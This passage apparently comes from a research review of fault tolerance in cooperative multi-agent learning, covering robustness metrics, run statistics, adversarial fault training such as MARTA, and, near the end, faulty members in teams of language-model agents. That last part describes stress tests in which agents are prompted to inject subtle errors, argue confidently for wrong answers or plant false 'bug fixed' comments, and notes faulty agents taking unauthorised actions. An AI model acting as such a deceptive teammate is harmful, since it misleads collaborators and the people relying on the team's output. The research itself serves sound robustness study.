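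Mutual trust, the share of neighbouring reliable pairs that heed each other, needs a similar correction. If agents heed 40% of their reliable neighbours independently of each other, 16% of pairs heed each other. A low figure is therefore evidence of poor coordination only if it is below the square of the one-way rate. Fung and colleagues also record mutual trust as 0 when no two reliable agents are adjacent. On their 16-agent grid with 25% reliable agents, this should happen in about 22% of random placements, which lowers the average for reasons unrelated to learning.

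### Task return and the worst case

Many tasks have no single right answer, so researchers measure the total reward, called the return. Gorsane and colleagues recommend always reporting the return alongside a measure specific to the task, such as the share of games won. The return falls when a fault removes a useful worker, even if the others adapt perfectly. In the chase experiment of Shi and colleagues, one of three pursuers stopped. Two pursuers trained as a pair would have been a useful baseline to show how much of the loss was avoidable.

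If later rewards count for less, the return also depends on when the fault starts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward lost at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one lost at the start, so tests that compare faults by return should start them at the same step.

The worst case is the lowest score over a set of faults. Keren and colleagues' definition is a worst-case standard, because the group has to pass it after every change in the set. They also give a weaker version that requires only the average over the set to be high enough. They measure this version, which is much easier to estimate from a sample.

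The lowest of many noisy scores is, on average, below the true worst score. Suppose a group does equally well under 50 faults, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 50 scores will be about 0.11 below the true score on average. With five faults, the gap would be only about 0.06, so testing more faults makes a group look less robust. Running the apparent worst fault again with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of the group's score under that fault.

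Raw and rescaled scores can also rank the faults differently. Suppose the trust method in the earlier example keeps $s$ at 0.6 against always-wrong agents but at only 0.3 against coin-flippers. Its success rate is 0.54 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so always-wrong faults are worse for the group. But the method closes 52% of the gap between trust-all and the oracle in the first case and only 17% in the second. Users need the raw score to decide whether the group is safe to deploy, but the rescaled score is more useful to a researcher trying to improve the method.

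### Recovery after a disturbance

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) define robustness as the expected return while a disturbance lasts. They measure resilience separately, by removing the disturbance, starting a new episode from the state it left the team in, and measuring the return.

This second score combines the damage already done with the team's ability to repair it. On the line of three agents, suppose the faulty agent falls silent after ten rounds. Expected success is then 0.15 if the agent was always wrong and 0.56 if it flipped coins. It stays at that level because A and B can now only copy each other. Success measured from this point makes the group look more resilient to the coin-flipping agent, although the group recovers from neither fault. To measure recovery alone, a researcher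 can subtract the success rate at the end of the fault from the later rate and divide by the amount lost during the fault, which gives zero in both cases here.

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, compare a disturbed group with an undisturbed one over time. Let $t_i$ be the time of the disturbance, $t_f$ the time of the lowest performance and $t_r$ the end of the recovery period. The failure profile $F$ is the disturbed group's total performance between $t_i$ and $t_f$, divided by the undisturbed group's total over the same period. The recovery profile $G$ is the same ratio between $t_f$ and $t_r$. The score for one disturbance is

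$$J = \frac{t_i + F(t_f - t_i) + G(t_r - t_f)}{t_r}.$$

A score of 1 means the disturbance made no difference overall. The group doesn't have to recover fully by $t_r$, and it can score above 1 if it does better than the undisturbed group.

The formula counts the time before the disturbance as perfect performance, so a later fault gives a higher score. If a fault halves performance for the last 20 rounds measured, the score is 0.67 when the fault starts at round 10 and 0.90 when it starts at round 80. Random faults also make the lowest point hard to locate. When one agent acts by coin flip, the success rate of a single run keeps fluctuating, so its minimum depends partly on chance. Averaging many runs before choosing $t_f$ reduces this problem.

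Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested their measure on groups of agents that harvest apples, which regrow only if enough are left. Such a group has several goals. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) tracks how much each agent eats, how many apples remain, how unequal the shares are and how long agents go without food. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) combines such indicators with a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest value. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 0.43. Good results on some goals therefore can't hide a collapse on another, but the combined score doesn't show which goal failed, so a report should list the separate scores too.

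If agents learn whom to trust, both their trust scores and their values have to recover after a fault. A group may return to its old success rate while its agents still ignore a repaired neighbour. Measuring the share of repaired neighbours that agents heed would detect this.

### Runs, intervals and spread

Results from two agents in the same run are not independent, because the agents trained together beside the same faulty neighbours. The evaluation episodes in each RLTC run also share one placement and one set of learned policies, so the sample size for comparing methods is 30, the number of runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) likewise treats each retraining run of a language model as one observation, however many answers the model gives.

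Fung and colleagues report significant differences without naming a statistical test, and their error bars show one standard deviation between runs. A standard deviation describes how much runs differ and does not shrink as runs are added. A 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty of the mean. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual approximation, $\mu \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\mu$ is the mean over $n$ runs and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. With 30 runs and a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval is the mean plus or minus 0.036. The standard deviation is also useful, because a user who deploys a single group faces the full spread.

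The number of runs needed to detect a difference between methods rises with the square of the spread in results and falls with the square of the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that with the variation between its training runs, it takes 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of five percentage points and about 100 to detect a gain of two.

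At $p = 0.9$, the gain from a given trust policy is 2.25 times smaller under coin-flip faults than under always-wrong faults. By this rule, coin-flip tests would need about five times as many runs if the spread stayed the same. In the copying model, though, the spread caused by differences between placements and learned policies shrinks in the same proportion as the gain, because those differences affect success through $s$. The spread from luck within episodes doesn't shrink in that proportion, but extra evaluation episodes reduce it without more training.

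Using the same placements and seeds for every method also reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between placements partly cancel out. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) pairs its methods on 50 training seeds and reports the average of the 50 differences. If two methods' scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8 across placements, pairing them requires only a fifth as many runs.

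Results from very few runs can look more certain than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from 3 and 20 runs, each with a different random seed. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 runs than with 3, because the first three happened to agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) finds that intervals from three runs are too narrow, but that about ten runs per task are enough when results are combined across tasks. Gorsane and colleagues use ten as their default. In an example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an accurate estimate of average performance required 30 runs.

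For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a run ends in a wrong decision, a Wilson interval works even when every run has the same result. Berdoz and colleagues use it with 25 runs per configuration. If none of the 25 ends in a wrong decision, the true rate could still be as high as 13%. If none of 50 does, the upper limit is 7%.

Many papers omit this information. Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues examined 29 newer papers in *How much can change in a year?* (2023) and found that 31% reported a measure of spread, compared with 33.8% in the earlier set.

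The interquartile mean, which Gorsane and colleagues suggest for combining results across tasks, can hide failures in tests with faulty agents. It drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This prevents a few unusual runs from dominating the result, but in a robustness test those runs may be the failures the researcher is looking for. If a group scores 0.9 in 16 placements and 0 in the other four, its mean is 0.72 and its interquartile mean is 0.9. A plot of all 20 scores shows the four failures.

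## How do trained teams fare when a member acts at random, freezes or works against them?

Most of the faults described so far were wrong messages, which a careful neighbour can ignore. A faulty agent can also take wrong actions, which change the shared environment. If a robot stops in a doorway, lowering its trust score does not clear the way. Teams that learn together are also vulnerable because each member adapts its policy to what its teammates usually do, so habits that worked throughout training can fail when a teammate is faulty.

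### Lost labour, random interference and targeted interference

Suppose three robots push a crate, each adding one unit of push towards the goal, until one develops a fault. If it stops, the net push is 2. If it pushes forwards or backwards at random, the net push is 3 or 1 with equal probability. If it always pushes backwards, the net push is 1. The effect on the task depends on how much push the crate needs.

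| Push needed | One robot stops | One pushes at random | One pushes backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always moves | Always moves | Always moves |
| 2 | Always moves | Moves half the time | Never moves |
| 3 | Never moves | Moves half the time | Never moves |

When the stopped robot fails, the team loses only that robot's push. The random robot also contributes nothing on average, but it sometimes helps and sometimes cancels a teammate's push. The team is therefore better off with the stopped robot if two units of push are enough, and with the random one if all three are needed. The hostile robot withholds its own push and also cancels a teammate's, so it does at least as much damage as either of the others.

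A frozen agent either does nothing, like the stopped robot, or repeats a single action, in which case the harm depends on the action. A robot stuck pushing forwards still does its job, but one stuck pushing backwards does as much damage as a hostile one. A traffic light stuck on green for one road permanently blocks the crossing road, whereas one that changes at random still lets traffic through on both.

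Teammates can do more about some faults than others. Suppose two agents each choose one of four doors at the same time, and score 1 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. During training they settled on door 1. The table gives a reliable agent's average score after the first round under three rules. The frozen partner is stuck at a door picked at random, and the hostile partner knows the reliable agent's rule.

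| Reliable agent's rule | Healthy partner | Frozen partner | Random partner | Hostile partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose door 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Copy the partner's last choice | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

An agent that doesn't change its behavior scores equally badly with a frozen partner and a random one. Copying the partner removes the whole loss when the partner is frozen and doesn't lower the score when the partner is healthy. No rule improves the score with a random partner. With a hostile partner, no rule can guarantee a score above 1/4, and the rule that guarantees 1/4 gives up three-quarters of the normal score. A team can therefore prepare for a predictable fault with little loss of normal performance, but may lose much of it by protecting itself from a hostile member.

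### Random and worst-case actions across 18 tasks

Li and colleagues, whose measures of robustness and recovery appeared in the previous section, tested trained teams against random and worst-case actions on 18 tasks from four simulated environments. In six tasks, a pair of robotic hands catches, stacks or turns objects, and in another six, drones fly in formation or avoid obstacles. Three tasks involve traffic, where the agents are signals or cars in a convoy, and three involve controlling voltage in power networks with 6, 22 or 38 agents.

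The researchers trained the teams with three algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. Each uses a critic, a network that estimates how good the agents' situation or actions are. The critic can use information from the whole team during training, but each agent acts only on its own observations. MADDPG adds noise to the agents' actions as they learn, while MAPPO and HAPPO learn probabilities for actions and change them in small steps. HAPPO suits teams whose members have different roles.

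The study's 82,620 experiments come from 3,060 trained teams, each evaluated 27 times. There is one team for each combination of 5 random seeds, 18 tasks and 34 versions of the training settings. One evaluation has no disturbance, 13 measure performance during a disturbance and 13 measure recovery from it. Six of the 13 disturbances affect what agents observe, six affect their actions and one changes the environment, for example the weight of an object.

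The action disturbances combine three kinds of behaviour with two scopes. An agent may act at random, which Li and colleagues relate to actuator errors, communication failures and power fluctuations. It may take the greedy worst-case action, the one that looks worst at that moment. Or it may follow a learned worst-case policy, which the researchers train to minimise the team's reward over the whole episode. If $\pi$ is the agent's normal policy and $\hat\pi$ the faulty one, the agent acts according to

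$$\varepsilon\hat\pi + (1-\varepsilon)\pi.$$

The researchers set $\varepsilon$, the probability that an agent's action is disturbed at each step, to 0.1 when all agents are affected and to 0.2 when only one is. In a task with two drones, both settings disturb an average of 0.2 actions per step. In the power network with 38 agents, the first setting disturbs an average of 3.8 actions per step and the second still disturbs only 0.2. So in large teams, the two settings differ in the total amount of disturbance as well as in how it is spread. An agent that misbehaves in one step out of five also still acts normally most of the time. For a single agent with a learned worst-case policy, the paper's appendix gives a probability of 1, not 0.2. If that is right, this agent misbehaves five times as often as the single random agent, and comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of hostility.

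The greedy behaviour also varies between algorithms. If the algorithm provides a Q-function, an estimate of the future reward for each action, the faulty agent takes the action with the lowest estimate. Otherwise it takes the action to which its normal policy gives the lowest probability. MADDPG learns a Q-function, while MAPPO and HAPPO normally do not. An unlikely action may be harmless, so the greedy fault may be a stronger attack on MADDPG than on the other two.

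The study allows a comparison of random and hostile behaviour, but none of its 13 disturbances is a frozen agent, so it does not directly test fixed-output faults.

### Does robustness carry over?

Li and colleagues found that teams that perform well without disturbances usually also cope well with mild ones, but this connection weakens as the disturbance does more damage. Across disturbances, the relationship between the amount of damage and the strength of the connection was nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for recovery. A researcher can therefore expect ordinary training to help against mild disturbances, but not against a fault that ruins the task.

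Action disturbances fitted this pattern poorly. Their correlation for robustness was only 0.37, which could be due to chance. It was this low because MADDPG teams withstood faulty actions much better than the others, and without MADDPG it rose to 0.69. MAPPO and HAPPO did better when the disturbance affected observations. The researchers suggest that MADDPG agents cope with random actions because noise affects every agent's actions throughout training. This is plausible, but when they varied the amount of noise, the effect depended on the task, and more noise did not reliably make teams more robust.

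Li and colleagues then put the scores from different tasks on a common scale and measured, for each pair of disturbances, whether teams that did well under one also did well under the other. The correlations were significantly lower between disturbances of different kinds (observation, action and environment) than between disturbances of the same kind. They also differed between disturbances that affected all agents and those that affected one. The researchers conclude that robustness does not generalise across kinds of disturbance or across the number of agents affected.

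The tests don't fully support this conclusion. The researchers describe the different kinds as uncorrelated, but their analysis of variance shows only that some correlations are lower than others, not that they are near zero. The analysis also appears to count each pair of disturbances twice. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the reported degrees of freedom imply 156 values. The test of scope implies 144 values, which is what 12 disturbances would give if each pair were counted twice and each disturbance's correlation with itself were included. If the pairs were counted twice, counting them once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between kinds would remain significant, but the difference between one agent and all agents probably would not.

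However, earlier work supports the conclusion about scope. M3DDPG is a version of MADDPG in which each agent trains as though the others might act against it. According to Li and colleagues, it learns to withstand small disturbances to every agent but fails when a single agent is severely disturbed. They also cite EIR-MAPPO, a method for teams with hostile members, which withstands faulty actions but remains vulnerable to false observations.

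Comparing random with worst-case actions, which are the same kind of fault, would be most useful for choosing a fault model. Li and colleagues plot the correlations between the two but do not discuss them separately. Even a high correlation would not settle the choice, because it would only mean that the same teams rank highest under both faults. A team could rank first under both and still lose almost every time under worst-case actions.

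The training settings affected the results as much as many supposed improvements in method would. Changing a single setting altered undisturbed performance by up to 190% on some tasks, and altered robustness by up to 1,123%. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Choosing the best settings for each task raised average robustness by 35% and recovery by 60%. Applying the chosen settings to ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams, raised its robustness by a further 66%.

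Some of these gains come from selection. One setting keeps the version of the team with the best combined score for normal performance, robustness and recovery, so that score cannot be lower than the final version's. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same scores they reported, so the improvement might be smaller under new disturbances. Even so, a fault-tolerant method that appears to beat its baseline by 30% may only have had better settings.

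### Choosing when an agent fails

A researcher can prepare a team for faults by causing some during training. If the faults occur at random moments, most happen when little is at stake. If a hostile agent is always present, the team may become too cautious. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems with a method called MARTA. An earlier version was titled *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints*.

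MARTA adds two learners to a team of $N$ agents during training. At each step, the Switcher either does nothing or selects one agent to fail. The Adversary then chooses the failed agent's action, either at random or to do the most harm, while the other agents act normally. The team learns to maximise its reward, while the Switcher learns to minimise it. But the Switcher incurs a penalty $c$ for each fault, so it benefits only if the fault reduces the team's reward by more than $c$.

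Suppose the team expects a future reward of 20, and the worst available fault would reduce it to 12. The damage is 8, so the Switcher causes the fault if $c$ is 5 but not if $c$ is 10. As $c$ approaches zero, the Switcher comes to cause every harmful fault, and MARTA becomes ordinary training against a constant adversary. A variant called MARTA-B limits the number of faults instead of using $c$. The Switcher tracks how many remain, so it can save them for important moments.

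Mathematically, the value of a situation $s$ to the team satisfies

$$v(s) = \min\left\{c + \min_{i,\,a^i}\max_{a^{-i}} Q(s,a^i,a^{-i}),\; \max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]\right\}.$$

Here $a^i$ is the failed agent's action, $a^{-i}$ are its teammates' actions and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next situation $s'$. The expression before the comma is the value when the Switcher causes the most damaging fault, including the penalty for causing it, and the expression after the comma is the value when all agents act normally. The Switcher picks the option with the lower value.

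Mguni and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one value in each situation, whether the team or the Switcher commits to its policy first. They show that applying the formula repeatedly brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so that both converge to the same answer. A form of Q-learning also converges to that answer with probability 1. At that point, no agent can increase the team's reward by changing its own policy.

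The proof requires the environment's long-run behaviour to be stable, the rewards to have finite variance and the Switcher to intervene only a finite number of times. It covers agents that store their estimates in a table or compute them as a weighted sum of fixed features. With a weighted sum, the result may differ from the true values by up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error those features allow, which is about seven times that error when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend directly to deep neural networks, which they use in their experiments.

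The formula also favours the team because the teammates choose their actions after the failed agent, as though they could see its action first. In the door game, this would let the reliable agent match a hostile partner every time and score 1. When both choose at the same moment, the reliable agent cannot guarantee more than 1/4.

### What MARTA achieved

The researchers added MARTA to two standard algorithms: VDN, which adds up the agents' individual value estimates to get one for the team, and QMIX, which learns how to combine them. In Traffic Junction, agents must cross intersections without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, several agents may have to stand beside a piece of food to collect it. In SimpleTag, pursuers chase a target. The last three tasks are battles from the video game StarCraft, with three to eight agents on the team. The table gives the average return at the end of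 training, with faults present.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| SimpleTag | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8 agents | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
| StarCraft, 5 agents of two types | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

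MARTA had the higher average in all twelve comparisons, which would be very unlikely if it had no effect. The individual gains are less certain because each average comes from only three seeds. The largest gain, 117% for VDN in the three-agent battle, is one of the least certain. Plain VDN averaged 2.57 in that battle, with a standard deviation of 3.14. The average with MARTA was 3.0 higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.1, so it could be due to chance. The gains in SimpleTag are much clearer.

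Teams can also perform poorly despite large percentage gains. On a StarCraft map with the same name, teams that Li and colleagues trained with MAPPO and tested without faults had a return of 18.6. If the two studies use the same reward scale, the MARTA teams doubled the baseline's score but still lost most of the normal return. The fault settings also vary between tasks and algorithms. In the three-agent battle, faults occurred with probability 0.4 per step for VDN and 0.2 for QMIX, so the gains do not show which algorithm benefits more.

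Mguni and colleagues considered both uniformly random and worst-case faults, but these results do not separate the two, so it is unclear whether MARTA helps more against random or hostile teammates. The door game suggests that training should make little difference when a partner's random actions directly decide the outcome, and more when teammates can avoid that partner.

The researchers compared MARTA with EIR on four tasks, separating faults that always affect the same agent from faults that move between agents. When the same agent failed with a constant probability in training and testing, the two methods performed about equally. When any agent could fail during testing, in a pattern that differed from training, MARTA did better on all four tasks. This result is relevant to methods such as RLTC, whose agents learned to handle faulty neighbours in fixed positions.

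An experiment on SimpleTag gives the best evidence for choosing when faults occur during training. The researchers replaced the learned Switcher with one that caused faults at random moments, and the resulting team did much worse. Both teams trained with faults, so exposure alone cannot explain the learned Switcher's advantage. In Traffic Junction, the learned Switcher caused most of its faults at intersections, entrances and exits, where a wrong move is most likely to cause a collision.

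*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's action affects its teammates in teams without faults. It uses a learned model of the environment to predict the teammates' next few steps, first with the agent's actual action and then with alternatives in its place. The measure is the average distance between these predictions. A random-action fault also replaces the agent's action, so the measure could help identify when such a fault would disturb the team most. It would not show how harmful the fault is, because a large effect can help or hurt. *MAGIC* separately estimates whether the team's expected reward rose.

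MARTA's training faults last only about one to two steps on average, because each fault ends after each step with a probability that the researchers chose from values between 0.5 and 0.95. Mguni and colleagues mention stuck actuators among the faults they want to address, but neither of their two fault behaviours keeps repeating an action. A team that can handle a bad move at an intersection may still fail to cope with a vehicle that stops there permanently.

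### When a teammate stops for good

Shi and colleagues designed their earlier method, AACFT, for crashes that last for the rest of the episode, and based it on MADDPG.

A failed agent leaves meaningless values in the inputs to the other agents' networks. AACFT replaces these values in the critic's inputs with an extreme number that marks the fault. This makes the fault easy to detect, but a network may react strongly to such a large input, which can disrupt learning. AACFT therefore also uses attention, which weights each piece of information before combining them. The network can then learn to put almost no weight on the failed agent's observations.

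The agents that choose the actions need more flexibility, because a failed teammate can still matter. Shi and colleagues tested this in four scenarios:

- In the abandonment scenario, the remaining agents have to leave the failed agent behind and continue the chase.
- In the recovery scenario, one agent carries valuable resources. If it fails, another agent has to reach it and collect them before the chase continues.
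- In the navigation scenario, three agents cover two landmarks, and the two remaining agents have to divide the landmarks between them after a fault.
- In the patrol scenario, an enemy disables one agent, and the other two have to stop patrolling and pursue the enemy.

In the recovery scenario, the agent responsible for collecting the resources put nearly all its attention on the failed teammate until it had finished collecting, then switched to the target. A trust score that only lowered the failed teammate's influence would have removed the information the collecting agent needed.

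AACFT also changes which experiences the agents learn from. The steps before a fault are similar in every episode, whereas the steps after it vary with which agent failed and when. The method stores past steps, ranks them by how badly the current networks handle them, and selects the step at rank $k$ with a probability proportional to $(1/k)^\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ favours difficult steps more strongly. With $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 stored steps, for example, the most difficult step would make up about 13% of selections, compared with 0.1% if all were equally likely.

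For the first 40,000 episodes, this selection had little effect on the balance between steps before and after the fault. Later, AACFT chose steps after the fault up to about 30% more often than uniform selection would. The networks seem to have learned the ordinary task first and then concentrated on the fault. In the patrol scenario, teams learned no effective strategy without selective replay and did much better with it.

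Shi and colleagues compared AACFT with three alternatives in the other scenarios, using four training sessions for each method. MADDPG came close to AACFT only in navigation. A version of MADDPG with a separate critic for each possible fault beat AACFT in one case of the recovery scenario but did worse elsewhere. M3DDPG, which trains agents against teammates that might act badly, did worse than AACFT in every scenario, so this training prepared agents poorly for teammates that stop. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that robustness often fails to carry over.

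The researchers also varied when the fault began, with 2,000 test episodes for each starting step. AACFT completed the task in 79% of episodes when the fault began at step 5, 85% when it began at step 25, and 84% when there was no fault. The difference between the last two figures is small enough to be chance. If this was the chase described earlier, where a fault at step 5 reduced completion from 87% to 38% in a team trained without faults, AACFT avoided most of that loss. In that case, its completion rate without a fault was only about three percentage points lower than the other team's.

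This success depends on knowing that a teammate has failed. In AACFT, each agent's input labels its connection to every teammate as normal, out of range or faulty, and the training program marks the failed agent for the critic. That is reasonable when an agent falls silent, but one that moves at random while its radio works would still be labelled normal, so the team would have to recognise the fault before responding. Shi and colleagues plan to test other types of fault, and their software already lets users restrict a faulty agent's actions or add noise to its observations.

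### Comparing frozen and random teammates

None of these studies tests the same trained team with both a frozen teammate and a random one, and direct comparisons seem to be scarce. Recent studies usually include one or the other.

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests random actions by replacing every agent's action at each step with a random valid one, with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. The study compares a new method, LEICA, with MAPPO on five tasks, with eight seeds for each. LEICA won significantly more often at the two lower probabilities. At 0.4, under conditions the teams had met in training, LEICA won 30.1% of the time and MAPPO 29.4%, a difference well within chance.

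The same study also randomised the opponents' actions. At a probability of 0.4, both methods won almost every time under the conditions they had met in training. Whether random actions hurt a team therefore depends on who takes them. The test with random teammates also suggests that a severe enough fault can hide differences between methods, so a researcher who tests only one high setting could dismiss a useful method.

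*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) tests the loss of teammates instead. Drones collect data as a team, and after every step each active drone fails with probability $p$. The study compares a policy trained with a fixed number of drones to one trained with varying numbers. Both start the test with five drones. As $p$ rises, the success rate of the fixed-number policy falls sharply, while the other policy still succeeds most of the time. It had learned to work in smaller teams, although its training included no failures in the middle of a task.

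That policy does well even when $p$ is 1 and every drone should fail after the first step. The simulator therefore probably always keeps at least one drone flying. If so, the test at high values of $p$ mainly measures whether one drone can finish the work alone. A task that requires two drones at once could give a very different result.

Results from the two studies can't be compared by matching their probabilities. If each agent acts at random with probability 0.1, the team still takes 90% of its intended actions, however long the task lasts. If each agent stops permanently with probability 0.1 per step, about 12% of the agents are still working after 20 steps, unless the simulator protects some of them. A team that copes well with random actions at 0.1 and badly with failures at 0.1 may simply have lost far more of its intended actions in the second test.

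## How are faulty members modelled in teams of language models?

A language model can act as an agent if a program sends it a task and the other agents' messages as text, then passes on its replies. Teams of these agents debate questions, vote on decisions or share jobs such as writing software. A researcher can create a faulty member by changing its prompt, the written instructions it follows, or by altering its messages before the others receive them.

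As in simpler systems, a faulty member can fall silent, repeat one wrong answer, answer at random or put errors into some of its messages. A language model can also argue for a wrong answer. Reliable members make mistakes too, so even a team without faults rarely gets a perfect score.

### Errors in some of the messages

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) created faulty members in two ways. Their AutoTransform method rewrites an agent's prompt so that the agent keeps its role but makes errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts each of its messages with probability $P_m$, replacing a share $P_e$ of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. By default, $P_m$ is 1 and $P_e$ is 0.2, so a fifth of every message is wrong.

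Only AutoInject controls the error rate. Under AutoTransform, which rewrites agents' prompts, the agents sometimes made no errors, or lost track of their harmful instructions when other agents asked for corrections. AutoTransform lowered performance by an average of 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o, which followed the harmful instructions better. The same prompt can therefore produce a mild fault in one team and a serious one in another. The drops under AutoInject were closer together, at 12.1% and 11.3%.

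Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems with three kinds of structure. In a linear system, agents pass work along a chain. In a flat system they talk back and forth as equals, and in a hierarchical one a higher-level agent, such as a judge, oversees others that discuss the task. Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 5.5% in hierarchical ones. In their conclusion, however, they give drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems under the two methods.

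Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to the higher-level agent, which sees several agents' versions of the same work. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only programmer, so there was no other version to compare its code with. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of team structure from the effect of having several members do the same job. It also rests on few systems, because one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones were tested only on coding. Faults reduced performance most in coding, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in mathematics, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation.

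Huang and colleagues conclude that the share of faulty messages ($P_m$) matters more than the number of errors in each ($P_e$). But their results depend on which setting they held constant. Raising $P_m$ with $P_e$ at 0.2 did less damage than raising $P_e$ when every message was faulty. A clearer test would keep the total amount of wrong text the same. For example, it could compare making every message one-fifth wrong with making one message in five entirely wrong, since 20% of the text is wrong in both cases.

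Obvious errors can do less harm than subtle ones. When $P_e$ rose from 0.4 to 0.6, three of the systems performed better because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Most systems also performed better with syntactic errors, which break the rules of the programming language, than with semantic errors, which leave the code valid but make it do the wrong thing.

Injected errors sometimes improved the result. In one coding example, an agent spotted an injected error and asked for a correction. The programmer fixed an older mistake at the same time. The measured drop is therefore the net effect of harm and improvement, so a small drop doesn't necessarily mean that the team ignored the faulty agent.

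### The same wrong answer or different ones

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) varies both the kind of fault and the number of faulty agents. In its debates, five agents each propose an answer, read the others' answers and revise their own. Another model, the orchestrator, then decides the group's answer. The faulty agents either all argue for the same wrong answer or each choose a wrong answer independently. The table gives the share of questions that the group answered correctly without faulty agents but wrongly with them.

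| Faulty agents out of five | Same wrong answer | Independent wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

In a third version, three faulty agents sent different answers to different teammates, which is a Byzantine fault in the narrow sense. This changed only 5.7% of the answers, the smallest effect of the three versions, but it caused the most unauthorised actions, such as creating a file when the task only required an answer. The ranking of the faults therefore depends on what the experimenter measures.

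This comparison resembles the one between fixed and random outputs, but without the difference in error rate. The faulty agents are all meant to be wrong, and only their agreement with each other varies. Such a test needs questions with several wrong answers, because agents that are all wrong on a yes-or-no question necessarily agree.

The results are less precise than they look. The percentages imply that each figure is based on only about 53 questions, so the gap between 28.3% and 11.3% is nine questions. With one faulty agent, the two kinds of fault should be equivalent, because there is no other faulty agent for it to agree with. Yet the results differ by four questions, perhaps because of chance or the prompts' wording. The debating agents' replies are also partly random, so a few answers might have changed without any fault.

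Faulty agents may not do what their prompts describe. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the right answer was *Avatar*. One of the supposedly independent faulty agents proposed *Avatar* at first, but by the end of the debate all three had settled on *Titanic*. Researchers could check whether an experiment tested the intended fault by logging the messages the faulty agents sent.

The choice of model mattered as much as the kind of fault. When three faulty agents backed the same wrong answer, they changed 28.3% of the answers with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. Results from older models, including those of Huang and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much the same faults would harm teams of newer models.

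### Persuasive errors

On the consensus grid, a wrong value spreads as easily as a right one, but the effect of a message with an argument depends on how convincing the argument is. The chance that a listener changes its answer after reading the message is therefore an extra setting that a binary vote doesn't have.

Huang and colleagues give an example that isolates this effect. An agent noticed an error in a piece of code, but accepted the same code once it included a false comment that the bug had been fixed. All six systems were vulnerable to misleading comments like this.

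In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) modelled a persuasive faulty agent in debates between three agents. For each question, they slightly altered the right answer to get a plausible wrong one, then told the faulty agent to commit to it, give brief reasons and express no doubt. This is a fixed-output fault within each question, but the output changes from one question to the next and is always wrong.

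The researchers counted how often the honest agents changed their answers after the first exchange, and how many of those changes were harmful, meaning they ended in a wrong answer. The table shows the results on difficult mathematics problems for honest agents running on Llama-3.1-70B. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Third member of the team | Honest answers that changed | Changes that were harmful | Harmful changes among all honest answers |
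|---|---|---|---|
| Another honest Llama agent | 12% | 89% | 11% |
| An honest agent running a different model | 42% | 35% | 15% |
| A persuasive faulty agent running that different model | 44% | 90% | 40% |

The faulty agent made the honest agents change their answers far more often than another Llama agent did. Harmful changes were therefore nearly four times as common, although they made up almost the same share of all changes (90% against 89%). Harmful changes here include switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't lower accuracy.

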